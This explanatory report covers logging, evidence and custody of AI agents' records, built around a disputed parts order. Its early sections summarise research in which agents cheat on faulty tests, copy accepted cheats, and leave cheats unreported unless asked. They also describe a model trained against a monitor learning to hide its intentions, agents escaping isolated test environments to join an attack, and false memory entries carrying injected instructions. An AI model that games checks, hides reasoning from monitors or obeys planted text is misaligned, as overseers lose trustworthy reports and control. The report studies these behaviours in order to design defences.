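Even an accurate record can teach agents to misbehave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design and analysis of each experiment fixed in advance. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty visible test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

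Agents in teams could also open a file containing the code each teammate submitted in the previous round. An automatic label marked the code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't.

When working alone, 7% of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. With GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

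A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty, so cheating could start without a planted example. Vaid traced the first-round cheating to a sentence in the instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat the accepted label as permission and learn the method from the code, which remains visible after a rejection.

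When an honest teammate named the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the file had no label, but 82% cheated if it was labelled "accepted".

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating carried over to a new problem mainly when agents stayed in the same conversation. In that case, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

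Vaid tested only programming tasks with a faulty check, but a purchasing history could have a similar effect. Suppose orders above £10,000 need a second approval, and the record shows that an agent split a £16,000 order into two equal orders, both marked "completed". An agent that reads this learns that splitting an order avoids the second approval and that nobody objected. A filter like CoMem's might even promote this tactic because it succeeded.

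Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Similarly, the manufacturer could withhold the label "completed" until someone had reviewed the purchase. The manufacturer could also hide rejected conduct from its agents, although Vaid hasn't tested whether that stops the conduct from spreading. Auditors would still need to see the rejected conduct, so the manufacturer would have to keep it in the archive and give its agents a filtered view.

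### Why teams of agents check less

Agents may also check less when they share the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders that shared a workspace. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

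With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' software. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models in a second task, which was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation.

The teams tested the complete software less often and noticed fewer harmful results. When they did notice one, they were less likely to fix it, because each coder tended to stay within its own part of the job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. The table gives their estimates for the sepsis task across five Claude models.

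| Change to the team | Extra cases caught (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained by more testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5, not statistically significant | 74% |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Specification and lead | 31.8 | 62% |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole system who could change any file. The specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have made the coders' decisions more cautious without making them test more. The chat helped less reliably, perhaps because it let agents raise problems but made nobody responsible for solving them. In the recommender task, these behaviours explained less of the gap.

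Two companies' agents could fail in the same way if both saw the doubtful figure on the stock-planning board and each left it for the other to check. The supply agreement could name one agent to check the figure and allow that agent to put an order on hold. It would have less power than the safety lead in the experiment, since it couldn't change the other company's files.

### How a false entry spreads

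Agents will use information from a shared store without knowing who wrote it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents half of a calculation each and a shared data store, which each agent's instructions described as its own workspace. Neither agent was told that the store was shared or that other agents existed. With GPT-6 Astra, both agents found the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in an independent replication. When each agent had a private store, they never did. In another test, the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand without naming an author, and all four models found and used them.

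In July 2026, outside any planned experiment, agents in OpenAI test environments that were supposed to be isolated found each other through a shared cache of software packages and turned part of it into a message board. In an investigation cited by Abrahamsson and colleagues, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on the board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

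An agent can catch a false entry if it can work out the answer itself, a check it lacks when it depends on someone else's figure. In one of Abrahamsson and colleagues' runs, two agents saved different results under the same name. One of them read the other's result, 77, recognised it as wrong for its own task and submitted 52.

Suppose an attacker adds a false note to the manufacturer's shared memory that the distributor has changed its bank account. The purchasing agent copies the new account number into a payment request, and a payment agent then logs a transfer to the "confirmed account". A third agent finds three entries that agree, all originating with the attacker. The note could also contain an instruction, such as to skip the usual approval, and a model might follow it because data and instructions both reach it as text.

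### Containing a false entry

The manufacturer could label each entry with its author and require copies to cite the original, so the third agent could see that there was only one source. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating agents' data, giving each agent its own set of names for entries and logging access.

LogAct also helps separate evidence from instructions. Every entry has a type, such as a message, an intended action or a policy, and each component may write only certain types. Only administrators can write policies, so the attacker's note couldn't change the approval rules. The note could still lead the model to propose a payment, so separate checkers vote on each action before it takes effect.

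Balakrishnan and colleagues tested these checkers on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. Fixed rules cut the success rate of attacks on an older model from 48.2% to 1.4%, but they also cut its success rate on legitimate tasks from 81.4% to 49.5%. Letting a language model overrule the rules brought success on legitimate tasks back up to 78.4%. The researchers derived the rules from the model's earlier runs on the benchmark, so the rules would probably stop fewer unfamiliar attacks.

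If a false entry gets into the record, the company can use an event log to rebuild the shared state as it was before. In *L3M* (2026), a system built around such a log, rewinding removes everything after the chosen point from the model's view. It also discards honest work done since then. If entries cite their sources, the company can instead remove only the false entry and those that relied on it.

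Hiding the entry from agents is probably safer than adding a correction beside it, since 68% of Vaid's agents still copied a cheat after an audit had reversed its acceptance. The archive should keep both the entry and the correction. These steps would not recover the money, which the manufacturer would have to pursue through the bank.

### Do agents behave differently when recorded?

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming problems that it could pass only by cheating, and added one sentence to its instructions.

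| Added sentence, in summary | Cheats in 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases to pass the tests | 1 |

The agent's success on ordinary problems didn't measurably change. The agent cheated least often under the plain rule, which didn't mention an observer, so the recording notice may have worked by reminding the agent what was expected.

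Ghosh also falsely told the agent that one of its tools was unrecorded, to see whether it would shift its cheating to that tool. The agent cheated on four of 60 tasks and never used that tool to do it, although the test could have missed a small shift. The evidence on deterrence comes almost entirely from one model, because the other Claude models Ghosh tested rarely cheated in the first place.

In one study, the agents disclosed all 55 of their cheats when Ghosh asked for a final report. Without that request, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had mentioned none of their 52 cheats. A company could have its harness ask for such a report after every task and add the answer to the record.

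A recording notice takes almost no effort to add, but it may not be enough if the record also contains bad examples. Most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat that had been accepted, even though they had an explicit rule against cheating. Neither study tested a recording notice together with an accepted cheat.

Using records to train agents also risks teaching them to hide their intentions. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who rewarded a model during training for reasoning that a monitor found acceptable. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating and learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning. A manufacturer that trained its purchasing agent to produce clean records might get the same result.

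## What records does the law require, and what weight do courts give them?

The EU's AI Act contains probably the best-known legal duty to log what an AI system does, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it would not apply to either agent in the bearings order. In most dealings between companies' agents, the companies decide what to record, and any court or arbitrator that hears a dispute has to decide what the record proves.

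### Logging under the AI Act

Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device. It can also be high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or scoring a person's credit.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people notice when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it after its release and while it is in use.

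Article 12 lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These systems must be able to record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For a hiring agent, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, digital signatures or delegation chains.

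*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual log entries, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a lack of oversight. The argument is plausible because Article 12 requires traceability that suits the system's purpose. But it doesn't mention roles, delegation or oversight, so a regulator might accept less than the paper calls for.

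Under the EU AI Act, both the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work, must keep logs. Articles 19 and 26(6) require each to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period. If a recruitment company uses a screening agent on the vendor's servers, the vendor may control most of the log. If the company runs the agent on its own servers, the duty falls mainly on the company.

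A company could comply with the Act by keeping a log for six months, and still delete it long before a claim arrives. In England, the other party to a contract generally has six years to sue for breach.

Article 21 requires a provider to give authorities access to the logs it controls if they make a reasoned request. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities. These duties don't give a counterparty the right to see the logs, but a court may order a company to disclose them.

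None of these requirements applies yet. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 August 2026 as the original start date for the high-risk rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that postponed the rules, entered into force six days before that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

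Technical standards should give companies a clearer idea of what to log. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging events in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that supports the Act. Both were still unfinished on 5 June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on it.

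The European standard matters more for compliance. Once the EU formally cites a European standard, the Act presumes that a system built to it meets the requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish *prEN 18229-1* on 30 May 2027, which would leave providers about six months before the first logging duties apply.

### Company agents that are not high-risk

Most of the agents that companies now use fall outside the high-risk category, including those that order parts, negotiate freight rates, book hotel rooms, answer customers' questions about deliveries or write ordinary business software. The category doesn't depend on the value of the transaction, so an agent that spends £10 million on steel has no logging duty under Article 12. An agent that filters job applications normally does, even if the job is part-time.

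A small change in how a company uses an agent can make the agent high-risk. The distributor's agent can check the manufacturer's credit without becoming high-risk, because Annex III covers the creditworthiness of people, not companies. If the customer were a sole trader, the same check might make the agent high-risk. If the manufacturer used software to rate its purchasing staff's performance from the purchasing record, that software could be high-risk under the employment heading.

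The Act also exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise cover, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

### Stricter rules for US securities brokers

US securities brokers have had much more detailed duties since long before AI agents existed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to create certain records under Rule 17a-3 and preserve them under Rule 17a-4. For each customer order, a broker must record the terms, the account, the time the order arrived, and the time and price at which the broker carried it out. It must keep these records and its business communications for at least three years, and other records, including its ledgers, for at least six.

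Rule 17a-4 also governs how brokers store electronic records. For many years the SEC required a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023, brokers may instead use a system with a full audit trail. The system must log each change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible, and it must allow the broker to recreate the original record. A hash chain alone would not be enough, because it cannot recover the original content of an altered entry.

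The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, says its existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. Its 2026 oversight report warns that agents may act beyond their users' authority and that their multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track what their agents do and decide.

If a broker's agent negotiated a bond sale with a client's agent by message, the broker would therefore probably have to keep the messages. It is less clear whether the rules cover the agent's tool calls and written reasoning, which never leave the broker's systems.

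### Voluntary guidance in Singapore and the US

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends that companies limit what each agent can access, give agents traceable identities, decide which actions need a person's approval, and monitor agents in use. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally responsible for their agents' actions whether or not they follow it.

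In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. The centre sought views on how agents could log their actions in a way that others can verify, and how to link each action to the person who authorised it. Those are also the main gaps in the bearings record, but the concept paper creates no duties to fill them.

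### What the law requires for the bearings order

The table compares the bearings order with a similar order for securities, in which a customer's agent deals with a US broker's agent.

| Entry | Bearings order | Securities order |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's approval and spending limit | No AI-specific duty | The SEC's broker rules don't require the customer to keep it |
| The handover from one agent to another | No AI-specific duty | No specific duty |
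| The order and when it arrived | Only as far as tax and accounting laws require | The broker keeps it for at least three years |
| Messages between the two agents | No general duty | The broker keeps those about its business for at least three years |
| The invoice or confirmation | Both companies keep the invoice for tax purposes | The broker sends a confirmation and keeps a copy |

In the UK, for example, companies must generally keep VAT invoices for six years. The invoice would show that the distributor charged £8,400 for 4,000 bearings, but not how the sub-agent got permission to order them. Neither company therefore has a specific duty to keep the entries that matter most to the arbitrator.

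No general rule requires the two companies to keep matching records or to share them, even if both agents are high-risk. If an employer's hiring agent dealt with a staffing agency's screening agent, both companies would have to keep the logs they controlled, but they could use different formats and clocks, and different names for the same applicant.

Regulators in some markets require parties to check that their records match. EU rules on derivatives traded outside exchanges require the parties to confirm the terms of each contract promptly and to compare their lists of outstanding contracts regularly, so that they find disagreements early. The manufacturer and the distributor could include a similar requirement in their supply agreement, for example that their systems compare open orders every night.

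### How US courts admit machine records

If the bearings dispute went to a US federal court, the court would have to apply the Federal Rules of Evidence, whereas an arbitrator usually has more freedom over what evidence to consider. The court would need to know that the log is what the manufacturer claims it is, and whether the rule against hearsay excludes any of its contents.

Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the current hearing and that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Under the rules as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, only a person can make a statement. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) explains that machine-generated data, such as the time an order arrived, is therefore not hearsay.

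The order itself should also cause little difficulty, since the distributor would offer it to show that the sub-agent placed it. But suppose the buyer had typed a note into the purchasing system that read "Told the distributor on Monday that we need a 20 mm bore". That is a person's statement, and the manufacturer would want the court to accept it as true. It would probably rely on Rule 803(6), the exception for business records, which has these conditions:

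- Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event.
- The company kept the record as part of a regular activity, and made such records as a regular practice.
- A custodian or other qualified witness confirms this in testimony or a certificate.
- The other side doesn't show that the source or the way the company prepared the record was untrustworthy.

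A company that only carries messages cannot use the exception to prove that what the messages say is true. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), which involved Facebook chats between a defendant and his victims, an appeals court held that Facebook's records of which accounts had exchanged messages, and when, were business records, but that the content of the chats was not, because Facebook neither verified nor relied on it. By the same reasoning, an outside log operator could probably vouch for when the two companies' agents exchanged messages, but not for the claims in those messages.

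Under Rule 803(7), a party can also use the absence of a record to show that something didn't happen, as long as the company regularly kept records of that kind and nothing suggests that they are untrustworthy. For example, the distributor could point out that its log of orders and cancellations contains no cancellation from the manufacturer. That argument would be much less convincing if the distributor's logging software discarded old events whenever a queue filled up, as Microsoft's specification allows.

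### Certificates and matching hashes

Since December 2017, a company has been able to authenticate electronic records with a certificate instead of bringing a technician to court. A qualified person certifies either that a record came from a process or system that produces accurate results, under Rule 902(13), or that data is a true copy, under Rule 902(14), usually because the hashes of the copy and the original match. The company must give the other side notice and a chance to challenge the certificate.

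*How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* gives the example of a technician in San Diego who copies a suspect's phone and sends the copy to a colleague in Atlanta for examination. Without Rule 902(14), both would have to testify. Under the rule, the technician could provide a certificate instead, and only the colleague would have to testify.

For the bearings order, a matching hash would show only that the court has the same log that the technician copied from the manufacturer's computer. The log could still be incomplete, or someone could have edited it before the technician copied it. Even with a certificate under Rule 902(13), the distributor could still argue that the information is unreliable.

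However, the possibility of tampering is not enough on its own to challenge an electronic record's authenticity. The distributor would have specific grounds if it held a signed hash from 14:02 that the manufacturer's log no longer matched. A shared record could therefore help a company contest another company's certified log as well as defend its own.

### Proposed rules for AI evidence

The hearsay rule doesn't cover an AI agent's statements because no person made them. A sub-agent's recorded statement "I checked the part number against the approved drawing" may be false, just as an employee's might be, but it isn't hearsay. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's proposal to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts could use the existing exceptions to decide which statements to admit.

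The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has considered a different approach in its proposed Rule 707. The rule would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert witness but that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. The party would have to show that the output rested on sufficient data and reliable methods. Under the May 2026 version, the party would normally need an expert to explain how the system produced the output.

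Rule 707 could apply to a language model's analysis of the bearings log, but probably not to most of the log itself, because the time and price of an order are not expert opinions. To offer a model's finding that the manufacturer's sub-agent had caused the failure, the distributor would have to show that the method was reliable. That would be difficult, since even recent models often misidentify the step that caused a run to fail.

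The committee's draft note on the rule would also encourage better records. It suggests that courts look at what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

In May 2026, the Advisory Committee decided not to advance proposed Rule 707 until it had consulted technology experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether courts need the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI rulemaking project.

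The committee has also drafted a rule on evidence fabricated by generative AI, but may hold it in reserve until courts need it. A company that alleged fabrication would first have to produce evidence of it. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft covers text as well as images and video, so it could apply to a fabricated log.

### What EU law presumes about a ledger

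Under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services, courts must presume certain facts about some electronic records unless the other side proves otherwise. Since the regulation was amended in 2024, courts must presume that the entries in a qualified electronic ledger are in the correct chronological order and that nobody has altered them.

To qualify, a ledger must come from one or more qualified trust service providers, which are companies that a national authority has approved and supervises. It must also establish where entries came from and make any later change immediately detectable. The manufacturer's own log would not normally qualify, and neither would a public blockchain such as Ethereum, because no approved provider runs it. A court cannot reject either record solely because it is electronic or unqualified, but a company that relies on it does not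 benefit from the presumption.

The presumption doesn't cover whether an entry is true. If the purchasing system wrongly recorded at 13:55 that the buyer had approved an order of up to £10,000, the court would presume that the entry was unaltered and in its correct place, but it would not have to presume that the buyer had given that approval.

eIDAS creates similar presumptions for other services, which may suit two companies better than a ledger. The table compares them with the US certificates.

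| Method | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US certificate under Rule 902(13) | The record came from a system that produces accurate results | Whether this entry is true |
| US certificate under Rule 902(14) | The copy matches its source | Whether the source was complete and accurate |
| EU qualified ledger | The order of the entries, and that nobody changed them | Whether they were true, and whether any are missing |
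| EU qualified timestamp | The date and time, and that nobody has changed the data since | Who wrote the data, and whether it is true |
| EU qualified registered delivery | Who sent and received a message, when they did so, and that nobody changed it | Whether the sender had authority |

Registered delivery provides much the same evidence as the signed receipts in PeerReview. If the sub-agent's order had gone through such a service, the manufacturer would have to prove that it had not sent the order, and the distributor could not easily deny receiving it.

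### When an agent's acceptance binds its company

A court could accept every entry in the record and still have to decide whether the manufacturer must pay. An AI agent is not a legal person, so unlike an employee, it generally cannot be an agent in the legal sense. Courts and legislators have mostly treated automated systems as tools and attributed the systems' actions to the people or companies that use them.

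Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under the Act, two companies' automated systems can form a contract even if nobody at either company knew about or reviewed it. The distributor would therefore not lose merely because no person had read the order.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed the question of attribution more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024. The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it. Its main rules would apply to the bearings order as follows:

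1. The contract would not be invalid just because no person had reviewed the agents' actions.
2. If the companies had agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action an order was, that procedure would apply. A clause that attributed every order signed with the manufacturer's key to the manufacturer would settle the point.
3. Without such a procedure, the order would belong to the company that used the system for that purpose. An unexpected result would not be enough to change this.
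4. The distributor could not rely on the order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the distributor knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it.

Suppose that, as in the original dispute, the manufacturer had allowed its agent only to collect quotes, and the companies had agreed on no procedure. The manufacturer could argue that it never used the agent for the purpose of buying. The distributor could answer that the manufacturer gave the agent valid credentials for the distributor's order service. If those credentials came with a delegation record marked "quotes only", the distributor should have known that something was wrong.

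The manufacturer therefore has a legal reason to show its agent's limits to the distributor, even though hiding them helps it bargain. A mandate for one exact order, as in Talea, would mostly avoid this conflict.

Past cases offer some guidance, although none of the best-known ones involved two language-model agents. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about claiming a bereavement fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. But the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract, and the tribunal handles small claims and does not set binding precedent.

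*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, is closer to the bearings dispute. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in 2017, B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The counterparties' trades were also automatic. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The court held that the trades were valid contracts and that Quoine had no right to reverse them, rejecting Quoine's argument that a mistake about the price made the contracts void. The programs always gave the same output for the same input, so the majority considered what the programmer of B2C2's software had known and intended. The programmer had set an extreme price as a fallback for when market data was missing, but had not known that the other traders would be mistaken about the price.

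That approach is harder to apply to a language model. The fallback price was in B2C2's code, but no programmer chose the wrong part number that the manufacturer's sub-agent copied into its order. A court might look instead at what the people who instructed and supervised the agent knew when it placed the order. The best evidence would be the agent's instructions, any warnings those people had received and the approvals they gave. So a company that logged only the final order could struggle to prove its case.

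## Who owns the record, and who should keep it?

The evidence a company needs in court may be spread across several organisations, any of which may have deleted its part before the dispute begins. The manufacturer might also try to keep evidence from the distributor by claiming to own its agent's messages. Neither EU law nor English law generally treats information itself as property, so naming an owner isn't enough, and the two companies have to agree on at least five rights separately.

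| Right | What it could mean for the bearings log |
|---|---|
| To hold a copy | Whether the distributor may keep the messages after the supply agreement ends |
| To use it | Whether the distributor may train its sales agent on the manufacturer's counter-offers |
| To disclose it | Whether the manufacturer may show the £8,400 price to a rival distributor |
| To exclude others | Whether either company may stop the log's operator from reading the messages |
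| To delete it | Whether the manufacturer may erase its part while a claim is still possible |

A company can have one of these rights without the others. For example, the distributor might be allowed to keep the messages for a future dispute but not to train its agent on them.

### What the law gives each company

Trade secret law mainly limits use and disclosure. Under the EU's 2016 directive, information qualifies as a trade secret if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. The manufacturer's spending limit would probably qualify. Both companies know the agreed price, and they could sue an outsider who stole it. But each learned the price lawfully, so neither could use trade secret law to make the other delete it.

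Copyright protects original expression, not facts such as a price or a time. In the US it also requires a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. Many of the agents' messages would therefore have no copyright there, though it would probably protect an engineer's drawing attached to the order.

The EU also has a database right, which lasts 15 years and protects a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 that money spent on creating the data doesn't count. A company would therefore have a weak claim to a log, because agents create the entries as they work. A platform that collected and checked logs from hundreds of companies would have a stronger one.

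The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) gives companies access to some data that others hold, mostly data from connected products. Its opening article, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)68* (2023), refers to data from such products and their related services. If the stock-planning board took its figures from storage bins that weigh their contents, the manufacturer could demand the bins' data. But a purchasing agent that is only software would not normally count as a connected product.

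The Act also removes the database right for data from connected products. *Looking at Article 43 of the EU Data Act* points out that the data holder can still block access with a contract or a password.

Two other parts of the Act may matter more for agents. One restricts unfair data terms that one company imposes on another, such as a term that denies the second company a copy of data it generated. The other helps cloud customers move their data when they change provider.

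The companies can allocate most of the remaining rights between themselves by contract. However, the supply agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and their contracts with other suppliers can grant overlapping rights. OpenAI promises its business customers that "You own your inputs and outputs (where allowed by law)". If both companies' agents use OpenAI's models, the distributor's offer of £8,400 is an output for the distributor and an input for the manufacturer. Each company then owns the same sentence under its own contract with OpenAI, and neither contract specifies which company may disclose it.

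### Who already has a copy

If both companies rent their agents' software and models, eight organisations could hold copies of the bearings order's record: the two companies and, on each side, an agent platform, a model provider and a cloud host.

| Holder | What it may have | What it probably lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Each company | Its own log, approvals and business records | The other side's instructions and tool calls |
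| Agent platform | The full session, if it hosts the harness | Approvals that people gave elsewhere |
| Model provider | Prompts and responses | Proof that an order took effect |
| Cloud host | Stored files, and prompts if it serves the model | A readable copy, if the customer encrypted the files |

Different companies can hold records of the same model's interactions. A company can use Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that on Bedrock, Amazon processes the data, so an investigator would have to ask about Amazon's retention terms rather than Anthropic's. Operators of outside tools also hold data, and each applies its own policy to what it receives.

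### How long model providers keep their copies

Companies' software calls a model through an interface called an API. The table gives the main terms for API customers in late 2026. The terms come from OpenAI and from two Anthropic documents, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and a guide to API retention.

| Data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and responses | Up to 30 days, in logs for detecting abuse | No more than 30 days |
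| Sessions of agents that the provider hosts | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Content that may involve misuse | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to two years if flagged |
| Use for training | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's permission |

These periods are mostly upper limits, so an investigator can't count on finding a copy on day 29. Anthropic promises deletion within 30 days in one description of its default, but says in another that it doesn't retain conversations by default, except for certain models.

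Customers can also arrange for zero data retention, under which the provider stores no prompts or responses after answering. These customers give up the kind of outside copies that Dai and colleagues used to check their second writer. Even without that arrangement, a customer can delete a hosted agent's session, and that customer may be the company whose conduct is in question.

The two providers handle data from their most capable models differently. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required data from its "covered models", which include Claude Fable 5.2, to be kept for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse can be seen only across many requests. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for such patterns while the content stays in storage the customer controls. This system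 protects confidential business data better, but it leaves the distributor without an independent copy of what the manufacturer's agent wrote.

With a 30-day limit, a record can be deleted before anyone knows there is a dispute. Suppose the sub-agent orders the bearings on 1 March, and the distributor ships them and sends an invoice on 3 March, with payment due in 30 days. The model provider deletes its copy of the order conversation by 31 March. The distributor first learns that it needs that conversation when the manufacturer refuses to pay on 2 April.

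The companies can avoid this by exporting records as their agents work. OpenAI keeps the logs on its compliance platform for 30 days and tells customers who need them for longer to download them continuously. A company also has to check what it is exporting. OpenAI says its separate API audit logs cover administrative events, such as changes to users and keys, but not prompts and responses, so they might show who created the sub-agent's key but not why the sub-agent ordered the bearings.

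### Four ways to keep the record

The companies have to choose a custodian, the party that stores the record and answers requests for it. Whichever custodian they choose, someone will be able to damage or withhold the record.

| Design | Who can alter it | Who can withhold it | How it could be lost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company keeps its own log | Each company, in its own log | Each company | A company deletes its log or closes | Each company |
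| One platform keeps a common log | The platform | The platform | The platform closes | Its users or its owner |
| An independent custodian keeps signed records | The custodian and the agent's operator, if they collude | The custodian | The custodian closes | Probably the agent's operator |
| The companies replicate a ledger | Enough members acting together | No single member | Every member loses its copy | Every member |

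Signed receipts make changes detectable in all four designs, as long as someone outside the colluding group holds them. They don't help if the custodian refuses to answer or has gone out of business.

For two companies with a standing supply agreement, separate logs and exchanged receipts are probably the best starting point. Both need logs anyway, and each keeps the other's signed messages. The manufacturer could still withhold internal entries such as the buyer's approval. The agreement could discourage this by letting an arbitrator assume the worst about any entry a company committed to with a hash but can't produce.

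*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that an independent custodian keep the record instead. SCITT is an IETF architecture for registering signed statements in a transparency log. The company that runs an agent would sign a record of each important action, such as a payment or a contract, and submit it to the custodian within five minutes of capturing it. The custodian would check the record's place in a hash chain, add it to an append-only store and return a receipt. An insurer or a counterparty could later verify the record without the cooperation of the company that runs the agent.

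The custodian's copy may contain less than an investigator needs, because the format requires hashes of the agent's input and output but not readable summaries. If the manufacturer deleted the original conversation, the custodian could not supply it. Gaps in the numbering reveal missing records, but not actions that the operator's software never captured.

Emirdag acknowledges that an operator and a custodian who collude could fabricate or suppress evidence. The proposal requires the custodian to have no financial interest in the agent's behaviour. But a custodian paid by the manufacturer has a reason to please it, much as an auditor has a reason to please a client. The two companies could reduce this problem by choosing the custodian together and splitting the cost.

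Emirdag works for VERIDIC, which publishes the record specification the draft builds on and would probably benefit if regulators or insurers came to expect independent custody. The draft is right that an operator's control over its own log is a real weakness, but VERIDIC's commercial interest is a reason to compare the cost of independent custody with that of exchanging receipts, which needs no third company.

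A replicated ledger adds little with only two members, because if their copies conflict, there is no majority to settle which is right. It makes more sense for a larger group in which no member trusts any other to run the platform, but each member then pays to store records of deals it took no part in.

### Why TradeLens closed

The shipping platform TradeLens is a partial test of the shared-platform design. It connected cargo owners, shipping lines, ports and customs authorities, recording events in a container's journey and handling its documents. IBM and a division of Maersk launched it in August 2018, according to FreightWaves' *TradeLens global data-sharing platform shuttering*. It used a blockchain, but IBM and Maersk controlled the service and could close it.

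Other shipping lines had reason to hesitate, because information about their customers and cargo would pass through a platform that a competitor had helped build and run. In 2018 Hapag-Lloyd's chief executive, Rolf Habben Jansen, argued that the platform needed governance that would make it a platform for the industry, not just for Maersk and IBM. IBM (2021) continued to describe it as "open and neutral".

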